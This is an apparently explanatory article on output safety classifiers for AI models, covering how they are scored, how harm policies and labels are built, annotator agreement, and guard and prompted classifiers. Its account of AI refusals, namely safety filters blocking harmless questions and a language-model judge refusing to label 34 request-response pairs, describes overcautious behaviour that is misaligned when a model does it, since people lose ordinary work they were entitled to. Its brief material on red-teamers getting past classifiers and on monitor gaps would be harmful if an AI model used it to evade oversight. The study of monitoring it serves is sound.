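# Safety classifiers for AI model outputs: how they are built, scored and checked for recall

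## What an output safety classifier does and how it is scored

An output safety classifier is a program that reads an AI model's responses and decides whether they break a harm policy, the developer's written rules on what the model must not produce, such as working malware or instructions for making a nerve agent. The classifier is separate from the model it judges, which is called the monitored model. It usually gives each response a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Responses that break the policy are called violating, and the rest are called acceptable. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, safety classifiers are widespread in chat applications.

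Developers also train the monitored model itself to refuse harmful requests. They need a second layer because, as Google explains in its guidance for developers, a model tuned for safety and working from a well-designed prompt can still write something harmful. Suppose users send 10,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 99% of them. That leaves 100 violating responses, and a classifier that catches 90% of those leaves 10. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since the requests that got past the model's training may be unusual, and the responses to them harder to recognise than the average violating text. The classifier still removes some of what the training let through, and the developer can change its threshold without retraining the model.

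Safety depends more on this layer as models become more capable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Without its safeguards, the model would have the same hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April to keep from the general public, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

### Before the model, after it, or over the whole exchange

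A safety filter can read the user's request before the model answers, the model's response, or both together. Some filters that read the request block it outright. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents behave in business tasks, the vendors' own filters stopped ten runs, nine of them at the agent's first call to the model, before it had used any tools. Anthropic's interface returned a stop reason of "refusal" and no content, while OpenAI's returned an error message about possible cybersecurity risk.

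An input filter runs before the model answers, so it can miss a query that looks harmless but draws a harmful answer. *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) tested this on 50 malicious queries to a health-related assistant. A language model judging the queries blocked 47, while the same kind of judge blocked all 50 when placed on the output. The three queries that the input judge missed had looked harmless but drawn harmful answers. Three queries are a weak basis for generalizing about the size of the benefit, but the reason for it is fairly clear.

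A classifier that reads only the response can also miss harm that depends on the request. "Yes, double that and leave it overnight" is fine as an answer to a question about bread dough but may be harmful as an answer to one about a toxic gas. An exchange classifier therefore judges the response together with the request that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads the request first, then the response in batches of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one after another) while the model is still writing.

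The researchers had red-teamers try to break the exchange classifier. The red-teamers found 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries, about half the rate for an older pair of separate input and output classifiers, which had 13 in 695,000. At the older rate they would have found about four, so this result only suggests an improvement. A second system made of exchange classifiers had nearly the same rate as the first, with 5 failures in 569,000 queries. That makes the drop easier to believe, although the target questions and the red-teamers' rewards had changed by then. The first exchange classifier also needed 50% more computation than the older pair.

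### Blocking in real time and flagging for review

Developers use the flags in two ways. The first is real-time use, in which the classifier runs during the conversation and the system acts before the user has the whole answer. The system may block the answer or respond in other ways. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a user seems to be trying to produce spam or malware, the system adds instructions to the model's system prompt, the standing text that steers its behaviour. It stops the response altogether only in a narrow set of cases. Anthropic also runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm on Claude.ai, and its flags bring up a banner with sources of help. With Claude Fable 5, some flagged requests go to a less capable model.

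A classifier that runs in real time has to be quick, because the user is waiting. The output judge in *Preventing Another Tessa* increased the time per prompt to 1.2 times the baseline. If the classifier reads the response as it appears, it also has to judge unfinished text, and one wrong flag cuts off a harmless answer. Wrong flags affect ordinary users. The writer of Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in the week of its release, and the filters moved him to a weaker model.

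In offline review, the classifier flags conversations after the response has gone out, and people or slower automated systems then investigate them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system at Anthropic that uses the monitored model as the classifier. After each response, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude assesses whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. Claude also adds a one-sentence explanation. Users never see the assessment. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system doesn't block anything itself, and real-time safeguards handle blocking.

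A flag raised after a response has been delivered cannot withdraw it, but it can lead to a warning or a closed account, and it can draw on far more material than one response. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) covers a monitoring service that Anthropic built because an attack can run over several requests that each look harmless alone. The service's automated systems search for patterns across requests and pass their findings to the customer's security team. The unit counted is then a conversation or a series of conversations instead of a single response. The share of bad conversations that a classifier catches can differ greatly from the share of bad responses it catches.

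### Four outcomes and the scores built on them

In every use, the classifier either flags a response or does not, and the response either breaks the policy or does not, so each judgement has one of four outcomes. The "positive" class is the one the classifier is meant to detect, here violating responses. A true positive (TP) is a violating response that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is an acceptable response that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it does not flag.

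Suppose a monitored model writes 1,000,000 responses a day, of which 1,000 are violating. The classifier catches 90% of the violating responses and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones.

| | Violating responses (1,000) | Acceptable responses (999,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (TP) | 9,990 (FP) |
| Not flagged | 100 (FN) | 989,010 (TN) |

Four scores follow from these counts.

| Score | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
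|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of violating responses that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Precision | share of flagged responses that are violating | TP / (TP + FP) | 900 / 10,890 = 8.3% |
| False-positive rate | share of acceptable responses that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 9,990 / 999,000 = 1% |
| Prevalence | share of all responses that are violating | (TP + FN) / all responses | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |

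Recall is also called sensitivity or the true-positive rate. Recall and the false-positive rate can be used to score any kind of safeguard. *ConceptGuard* (2025) uses both to score an added filter and the model's own refusals, so the two layers can be compared directly.

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that the classifier flags, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. Readers often confuse the two because both concern false alarms. The 9,990 false alarms are only 1% of the acceptable responses but 92% of the flags, so precision is about 8%. The false-positive rate is also an average, and it can be much higher for some kinds of text. At launch, Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups.

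Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is useless for scoring these classifiers. The classifier in the example gets 989,910 of its million judgements right, or 99.0%, while one that never flags anything gets 999,000 right, or 99.9%. Even if the example classifier's false-positive rate were cut to 0.1%, its accuracy would be 99.89%, still slightly below that of the classifier that never flags anything.

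### How prevalence drives precision

A precision of 8.3% means that about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, which sounds like a bad classifier. Most of the trouble comes from the traffic. There are 999 acceptable responses for each violating one, so a small rate of error on the acceptable side produces more flags than a high rate of success on the violating side. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and p for prevalence:

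precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Raising recall to 100% at the same false-positive rate increases precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead cuts false alarms to 999 a day and raises precision to 47%.

Test sets hide this because they tend to contain a high share of harmful material. In one test, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) ran three classifiers on 5,761 harmful prompts and only 600 harmless ones, a prevalence of 91%. The classifiers were Llama Guard 3 8B (a language model fine-tuned for safety judgements) and two smaller models. The last column below shows what each one's precision would be in a stream where one text in 1,000 is harmful, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate.

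| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision on the test set | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 70.8% | 3.8% | 99.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.6% | 4.8% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| DistilBERT | 77.1% | 10.3% | 98.6% | 0.7% |

Almost everything these classifiers block on the test set is harmful, but almost everything they would block on the imagined stream is harmless. The three also have nearly the same precision on the test set, even though DistilBERT would send reviewers more than twice as many false alarms as either of the others. The recalculation is rough because the test used prompts, not responses, and everyday harmless text may be easier or harder to classify than the 600 harmless prompts. The formulas for recall and the false-positive rate do not include prevalence, so these measures carry over from a test set to real traffic better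 than precision does, provided that the texts are similar.

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how the classifier is used. At 1%, a review queue is long, but a priority score like the one in self-assessment lets reviewers start with the highest-scored items. A blocking system with the same rate would block one in a hundred acceptable answers. The first version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues write that this increase and the computing it required made the system less practical to deploy. Their final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a trial on live traffic in December 2025.

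That last figure is a flag rate, the share of all responses flagged, rightly or wrongly. It caps the false-positive rate at about 0.05%, but it also limits recall. In the example of a million responses a day, it would mean 500 flags, and with 1,000 violating responses, recall could not exceed 50%. Responses that help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably much rarer than one in a thousand, so this limit may not matter in Anthropic's case, though the flag rate alone can't show whether it does.

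### Why precision is easy to measure and recall is not

To measure precision, a developer draws 500 of the day's 10,890 flags at random and has people who know the policy review them. About 41 will turn out to be violating, which gives a precision of 8.2%. The same sample can be used to estimate the false-positive rate. The developer divides the estimated number of false alarms by all one million outputs, which gives a very close answer because nearly all of them are acceptable.

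Calculating recall requires counting the 100 violating responses that the classifier missed. These are unlabeled and make up only about one in 9,900 of the 989,110 unflagged responses, so a person who checks a random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses will usually find none.

A developer can't calculate recall from the flags alone, because recall also depends on how many violating responses the classifier missed. Suppose the day's traffic held 3,000 violating responses instead of 1,000, and the classifier raised the same 10,890 flags, 900 of them correct. Precision would still be 8.3% and the false-positive rate would still round to 1.0%, but recall would fall from 90% to 30%. Prevalence can't be calculated from the flags alone either, because its formula also counts the misses.

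User complaints can alert a developer to false alarms, as Anthropic learned from the protein question, but not to missed violations, because a user who wanted a violating response and got one has no reason to report it.

One way around the problem is to use the conversations flagged by a stronger classifier in place of the unknown total of harmful conversations. Zhang and colleagues report that on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure relative recall, the share of another classifier's flags that the tested one also raises. Relative recall doesn't count harmful conversations that both classifiers missed.

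## Writing the harm policy and labelling examples

Someone has to decide which responses are violating before anyone can count the ones a classifier missed, and that decision starts with a written policy. People or language models apply the policy to examples, and the developer uses their labels both to train the classifier and to test it. A mistake in the labels can therefore go unnoticed, because the classifier learns the mistake and is marked correct for repeating it.

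### Writing the rules

Developers often define each kind of harm in a sentence or two, which is too little to label examples by because nearly every harmful topic also has legitimate uses. A question about how ransomware spreads may come from a criminal or from a hospital's IT department. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for users' requests whose policy pairs each forbidden behaviour with contexts that the classifier should not flag, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. Its developers finalise this policy before they generate any training examples.

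*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), by Berlin and Swanda of Cisco's AI security business, describes a harassment policy of more than 300 lines. The policy sets out what must be present for something to count as harassment and how to reach a verdict, and gives rulings on boundary cases, with worked examples. It merges the public description of the category, the human reviewers' workbook and the prompt for an automated classifier. These contradicted one another on points such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance is harassment, so the writers had to debate each conflict and record a ruling.

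The wording of a definition affects the labels much more for some harms than for others. Berlin and Swanda had a language model label 392 conversations under six definitions of each harm category, four of them from other organisations' published policies. For hate speech, the labels differed on no more than 2% of conversations. For non-violent crime, which covers everything from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, any two definitions differed on between 20.9% and 58.7%. Two classifiers with the same recall on "non-violent crime" may therefore be catching quite different content if their definitions differ.

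Developers look for gaps in a policy by trying it on hard cases. Anthropic asks outside experts in fields such as terrorism and child safety to name their concerns, then checks its models' answers to difficult prompts against its usage policy. Berlin and Swanda run models from several vendors on real conversations and look at where the results differ. If two capable models apply the same rule to the same conversation and give opposite results, the rule is probably incomplete. A person then reviews a proposed fix.

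A policy may also cover text that is harmless in itself. Under Anthropic's instructions for spotting chemical-weapons material, any response in cipher is a violation, whatever its content. Recall is the share of policy-violating text that a classifier catches, so it only approximates the share of harmful text caught.

### Response, exchange or conversation

The next choice is the unit of text to label, which can be the response alone, the exchange (request and response together) or the whole conversation. A refusal is acceptable however harmful the request was. An answer that looks harmless on its own, such as an instruction to double something and leave it overnight, can violate the policy when read with the question.

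Giving a response the same label as its request does not work. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares request labels with response labels on 42,000 request-response pairs. The two differ mostly where a malicious request received a safe response. Inherited labels would mark all of those responses as violating, so a classifier that correctly left them unflagged would have lower measured recall.

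Annotators should read the request to understand the response, but a harmful request should not by itself lead them to label the response harmful. The instruction sheet in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows the original request beside each response and tells annotators to base the label only on what the response contains.

Labelling whole conversations suits harms that build up over several turns. Berlin and Swanda give each conversation two labels, one for intent (someone tried to cause or obtain harm) and one for content (harmful material appeared). If a user asks for a defamatory message about a co-worker and the model refuses, the intent label is positive and the content label is negative. If a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse of a real person, the labels are reversed. A single label would not distinguish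 these cases. The content label is closer to what an output classifier should catch, but it also covers harmful text that the user pasted in, so someone still has to check whether the user or the model wrote it.

Labels can apply to a different amount of text than the classifier scores. Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges, but their classifiers score a response while the model is still writing it. A harmless opening paragraph therefore carries a "harmful" label if the rest of the answer is harmful.

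### One request, three answers

Suppose a user asks for a fake bank e-mail that collects customers' passwords. The table shows how an annotator might label three possible responses, first with a yes-or-no label and then on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Response | Binary label | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Declines, and explains how to recognise such e-mails | acceptable | 0 |
| Warns that phishing is illegal, then writes a convincing first paragraph | violating | 2 |
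| Writes the whole e-mail | violating | 3 |

Responses that fall between refusal and full compliance are the hardest to label. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts any usable step towards the harmful goal as harmful help, even if the response also includes a warning. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of how models refuse requests in English and Somali, counts an answer such as "I can't help, but here are some general principles" as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the request. Under that rule, a response that only observed that phishing emails tend to sound urgent would not count as compliance.

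Leaving "partial" undefined is risky. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses "partial compliance" for answers that seem cooperative but stay deliberately vague, and many of those would contain nothing a criminal could use. A rule based on what a reader could do with the text is safer than one based on its form. Experts need clear rules too, since the three researchers who labelled refusals for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disagreed over responses that asked for clarification, gave some help after stating a limitation, or corrected the premise of the question.

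A binary label is enough to calculate recall, but severity levels let the developer calculate it separately for the worst responses. The developer can also turn levels into a binary label by choosing a cut-off, whereas adding levels to binary labels means labelling everything again. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also separate refusals from answers rated "not at all harmful", which shows whether the model withheld something or had nothing harmful to withhold. But people find degrees of harm harder to judge than a binary label. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, disagreement at the severe end of the scale exceeded 20% for one of the models.

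### Where the examples come from

Real traffic most closely resembles what the classifier will process in use, but it contains few violating responses. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 responses contains about ten violations. Developers therefore add conversations that an existing detector has flagged. Berlin and Swanda took 200 suspected positives and 1,000 likely negatives for each category, then reweighted the results to match the traffic. Reweighting corrects the proportions, but the sample will still contain few of the violations that the old detector tends to miss, and a new classifier trained on it may miss them too. Privacy concerns can also prevent developers from using real traffic. Anthropic used text from contractors instead of its users' conversations for the harmless examples in its 2025 classifiers.

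Red-team conversations, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers, supply plenty of violating responses, but the task and the pay shape what those conversations look like. When Anthropic offered bounties for breaking a prototype of its weapons classifiers, an estimated 183 active participants worked on the same ten questions and were paid according to how many they got answered in enough detail. Some reports scored highly because the answers were very long. Red-team data may contain few examples of someone simply typing a harmful question and getting a harmful answer.

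Synthetic examples are examples that a language model writes on request. They are cheap and can cover harms that nobody has yet seen in traffic, but they reflect how that model writes harmful text, which may differ from real harmful text.

### From written rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-documented way of making synthetic examples. They call the written rules a "constitution". For chemical weapons, the process went roughly as follows.

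1. The researchers wrote a harmful constitution, with categories such as obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals, and a harmless one. The harmless list included school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. It also included crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting, because this classifier had only one job.
2. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, wrote requests covering all the categories.
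3. The same model wrote harmful and harmless responses to the requests.
4. Another model, working from a prompt, removed refusals that had slipped in. Without this step, some examples meant to be harmful would have contained only an apology.
5. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and recasting them in the style of known attacks.
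6. They added a pool of ordinary harmless requests and responses.

The model writes each example to fit a given category, and that category becomes the label, so no person has to label the examples. The labels are accurate only if the model follows its instructions, which is why Sharma and colleagues stress filtering out refusals and off-topic answers.

Adding examples generated from the harmless constitution to the general harmless pool improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier that has seen little harmless chemistry gives harmless chemistry high scores. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which lowers recall because more harmful responses score below it.

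Examples labelled harmless that closely resemble harmful ones help only if the labels are correct. An earlier version of the system also trained on attacks and supposedly harmless queries written by a language model. In early experiments for the chemical-weapons version, the researchers found that these queries were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier, so they left out all the data from this source. A safer method was to see which harmless topics a trained classifier wrongly blocked, add those topics to the harmless constitution and train again.

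### Labelling and measuring agreement

Examples from traffic and red-teaming arrive without labels, and it makes sense to start by labelling a small batch. For *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the researchers tested their written criteria and a language-model judge on 100 responses, and read the judge's reasons, before using it to label thousands more. Language models label quickly, but they sometimes refuse. The judge in *SomaliBench Eval* refused to label 34 of 800 request-response pairs, and an author labelled those by hand. Dropping them would have been a mistake, because the pairs a model refuses to label are presumably more harmful than average.

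To check whether labels are reliable, a developer has two or more annotators label the same examples independently. The percentage of examples on which they agree can overstate reliability when one label is rare, because annotators can agree on most examples just by both using the common label most of the time.

| | B: violating | B: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A: violating | 5 | 5 |
| A: acceptable | 5 | 85 |

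They agree on 90 of the 100. Yet each calls 90% of responses acceptable, so they would often agree even if they handed out labels at random at those rates. The chance of both saying "acceptable" would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and of both saying "violating" 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes 0.82 in all. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

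A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had called half the responses violating, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The low kappa in the example reflects a real problem, because the annotators agreed on only five of the 15 responses that at least one of them called violating.

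Real data show the same effect. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a program that detects refusals by their wording matched the human majority 80.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model rating harm in counsellors' responses also matched one annotator 80.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.387. It matched a second annotator more often, 86.8% of the time, but kappa was lower still, at 0.327. The published scores for the second annotator are consistent with a set of 91 responses, of which the annotator judged 82 harmful and nine harmless, with the model agreeing on only four of the nine harmless ones.

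Kappa has several versions for three or more annotators, and they can give quite different values for the same labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people and a language model all gave the same label to 948 of 1,050 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 and Randolph's was 0.87. Fleiss' version estimates chance agreement from how often the annotators used each label, which comes to about 77% here, while Randolph's assumes 50% whenever there are two labels. The paper prefers Randolph's for data like this, where one label is much more common than the other. It seems the worse choice for a developer interested in recall, because two annotators who each marked ten responses in 100 as violating, and never the same one, would still get a Randolph's kappa of 0.60.

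The raw counts in that study are more worrying than either statistic. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. If a classifier flagged exactly those 103, and the first person agreed about all of them, its recall would be 100% by the second person's labels and 64% by the first's. Statistical corrections for wrong labels can't determine which person read the policy correctly.

Kappa also depends on which examples the annotators see. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts that another classifier got wrong, where disagreement is to be expected. The annotators agreed most at the two ends of a four-point scale, "completely safe" and "completely harmful".

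### Why annotators disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreement into three causes: annotators may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. The researchers used part of a collection described in *DICES Dataset* (2023), in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. For each person, they fitted a simple set of rules that reproduced their labels, then compared those rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

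Some annotators marked conversations as unsafe because the user was offensive, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. Judgements also differed between groups. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly steered the conversation towards Mount Everest, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

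The three causes are hard to tell apart from labels alone. An annotator who marks a polite reply to a bigot as unsafe may have misread the instructions, or may think politeness was the wrong response. The DICES paper leaves separating sincere disagreement from error to future work, and fitting rules to people's labels doesn't fully solve the problem.

Language models also disagree about labels. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons, any two models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the responses. The dataset had no detailed guidelines, so each model had to interpret "unsafe" for itself. Berlin and Swanda's results suggest that a detailed policy can greatly reduce disagreement. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harmful content in 47.2 conversations per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and in 1.5 per 1,000 when given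 the full policy.

Detailed policies seem to work better for models than for people. Berlin and Swanda gave three people and three models the same long documents and counted how often the members of each group disagreed about intent.

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

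The human labellers tended to assign one category to a conversation that belonged in two, and to react to alarming words without working through the rules. This is plausible because nobody can keep hundreds of lines in mind for every category. But models can agree because they share a bias from training, so unanimity is weaker evidence of correct labels than the table suggests. Some disagreement also remains however detailed the policy is. When the researchers checked a sample of the models' remaining conflicts, most were ambiguous cases in which each model cited a different rule from the same policy. A person could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

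### Majority vote, adjudication or the full spread

The usual practice is to take a majority vote, so a response that two of five annotators call violating is labelled acceptable. Voting takes little effort and removes random slips, but it treats all three causes of disagreement alike. If three people misread the task and two understood it, the label reflects the misreading. Oesterling and colleagues also found that most demographic groups considered some responses unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe. A classifier trained on the majority's labels would not learn those objections.

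In expert adjudication, someone who knows the policy well reads the disputed response and decides. This can correct the label when most labellers misread the task, and every hard case can become a new ruling in the policy. It costs more and relies heavily on a few people's judgement.

The developer can also record the share of annotators who called a response violating, such as 40%. A classifier can learn to predict that share, and the developer can report recall separately for responses on which all annotators agreed. A system that blocks responses still needs a cut-off for deciding which to block. Oesterling and colleagues suggest extending a model of the majority's judgements with rules from under-represented groups, so that a response counts as harmful if any group considers it harmful. This would catch more of what minorities object to, but would probably increase false alarms.

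The best way to resolve disagreements between labellers depends on the harm. Whether a response gives usable help with a nerve agent is largely a matter of fact, so a chemist's label should override the majority view of non-experts. Judging whether a joke is demeaning depends more on opinion, so the range of labels is worth keeping.

### Faults that begin with the labels

When one model writes all the examples, the classifier may learn that model's phrasing along with the harm. It will then do well on test examples from the same model but may miss the same content in different words. This problem also arises when the training examples come from an older version of the monitored model. Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of variation, such as translation and paraphrase, generally made their classifiers more robust. Berlin and Swanda cite evidence that language models are biased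 towards their own text, so it also helps to have a different model label the examples.

A test set with too few harmless near-misses can hide a classifier's false positives, which may be rare on average but common near the boundary between harmful and harmless content. The chemical-weapons classifiers barely raised refusals on general traffic, but they blocked an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry questions. On a set of very hard chemistry questions, the false-positive rate reached 26%. The researchers attribute this mainly to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry, since larger classifiers did better.

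Policies also change after the labelling is done. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, recalls that relabelling the data for a traditional classifier once took weeks or months. His company sells a model that instead reads the policy each time it judges something, so a developer can change the rules by editing a document. But the old test labels still reflect the old rules. If a developer decides that quoting a slur in a history lesson is no longer a violation, and the classifier correctly stops flagging such quotations, each one counts as a miss against the old labels and measured recall falls.

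## Choosing and training the classifier

Once a developer has a policy and labelled examples, it can fine-tune a language model on the examples, give the policy to a general-purpose model, or fit a small formula to the monitored model's internal numbers. The most demanding of these designs takes thousands of times more computing than the least demanding. They also miss different responses, so the choice affects recall.

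### Guard models

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to act as a safety classifier. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, which Meta built from its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its input has four parts: the policy as a numbered list of harm categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The output is "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" verdict comes with the codes of the violated categories. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

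Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 request-response pairs for this model, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for testing. Some categories had very few examples. Only 96 responses broke the rules on suicide and self-harm, so the test set would contain about 24 of them, too few for a useful estimate of recall in that category.

The policy is part of the input, so a developer can change it later, but this works only if the model has learned to use the categories listed in the input rather than memorize the list. To train for this, Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories that an example did not violate. In other copies of the examples, they removed the violated categories and changed the label to "safe". A model trained this way should stop flagging sexual content when that category is missing from the list.

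### From a verdict to a score

A developer can't adjust a threshold if the classifier produces only a word. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the developer can read a score from the first token of the verdict. Using only those two logits:

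score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If the logit is 2.0 for "unsafe" and 3.0 for "safe", the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 20.09) = 0.27. The written verdict would be "safe", but a developer who sets the threshold at 0.2 would flag the response. Relying on the written verdict is the same as fixing the threshold at 0.5. Inan and colleagues calculate the probability of "unsafe" over the whole vocabulary, which gives a slightly lower score if other tokens have some of the probability.

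Some moderation services return a separate score for each harm category, and the researchers take the highest as the overall score. Llama Guard can also produce category scores, but only by running once per category with just that category listed.

Many evaluations use the written verdict anyway. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of a more efficient way to run certain language models, counted a response as unsafe if Llama Guard 3's output began with "unsafe", and treated unrecognised outputs as safe. Only one of 213,816 outputs was unrecognised, a stray "m" followed by "unsafe", so the default made almost no difference. The study also cut each answer to its first 1,024 tokens, which could matter more for recall because the classifier can't flag harmful text that it never receives.

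### Later guard models

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.19 million examples. Models with safety training rarely write violating responses, so the team generated these with base models, which have learned only to continue text. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. The team also paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, to keep the classifier from treating "make" as a sign of danger.

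The balance of safe and unsafe training examples affected Qwen3Guard's results. When the team doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1, the classifier labelled some borderline texts safe that it had previously labelled unsafe. Two developers with the same policy and the same labelled examples could therefore get different recall at the same threshold if they mixed those examples in different proportions. The team used this effect to find borderline cases by training one classifier on mostly safe examples and another on mostly unsafe ones, then marking a text "controversial" when their labels differed. Users of Qwen3Guard can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

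The report compares guard models by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The table gives average F1 over sets of English responses, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode. WildGuard is a guard model from 2024. The last column leaves out a test set that the Qwen team built itself from the chains of thought and answers of reasoning models.

| Guard model | Parameters | Average F1, seven test sets | Average F1, six public test sets |
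|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 70.7 | 70.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 83.6 | 83.6 |

On the public test sets, the smallest Qwen3Guard does as well as WildGuard with less than a tenth of the parameters, so size seems to matter less than training data. The choice of test set affects the score more than either. Llama Guard 3 scores 89.8 on one set and 45.2 on another, which seems to be largely because the sets follow different policies. Policy mismatch is the typical failure of a guard model, since a developer who downloads one also gets its makers' definition of harm. The F1 score alone doesn't show whether the mismatch lowers precision or recall.

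Guard models can also perform worse outside English. WildGuard's F1 on responses, for example, falls from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic. Running guard models takes a fair amount of compute because, as *Reflex-Guard* (2026) points out, each check needs a full run of a second language model.

### Policies supplied at run time

A prompted classifier is a general language model that is given a policy and a response and returns a verdict. It needs no special training, so it suits a policy that is still changing. Inan and colleagues used a similar method to adapt a guard model, Llama Guard, to new policies. They put the new categories in its prompt, sometimes with two to four examples of each, including harmless near-misses. OpenAI went further and trained an open-weight model, gpt-oss-safeguard, to reason about whatever policy the developer supplies.

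*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge separately whether responses to harmful requests refused and whether they gave usable harmful content. Its labels for harmful content agreed with a person's on 185 responses with a kappa of 0.86. The paper also tested a program that searches for set phrases, which costs almost nothing to run, but it labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

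A large general model is slow and expensive to run, and processing the policy adds to the expense. If the policy takes up 5,000 tokens and the response 500, about 91% of the text that the classifier processes is policy. Developers can store the computation for the unchanging part and reuse it. A model that reasons before giving its verdict takes even longer, and its score is often close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning has already determined the answer. This makes adjusting the threshold less useful.

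A prompted classifier may also lack the knowledge to spot a violation. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* tested a language-model judge as an output filter on chatbots for patients. The filter replaced any response the judge labeled incorrect with advice to contact a healthcare provider.

| Monitored model | Incorrect responses | Caught by the filter | Recall |
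|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 80 | 53 | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 23 | 44% |
| o3 | 15 | 3 | 20% |

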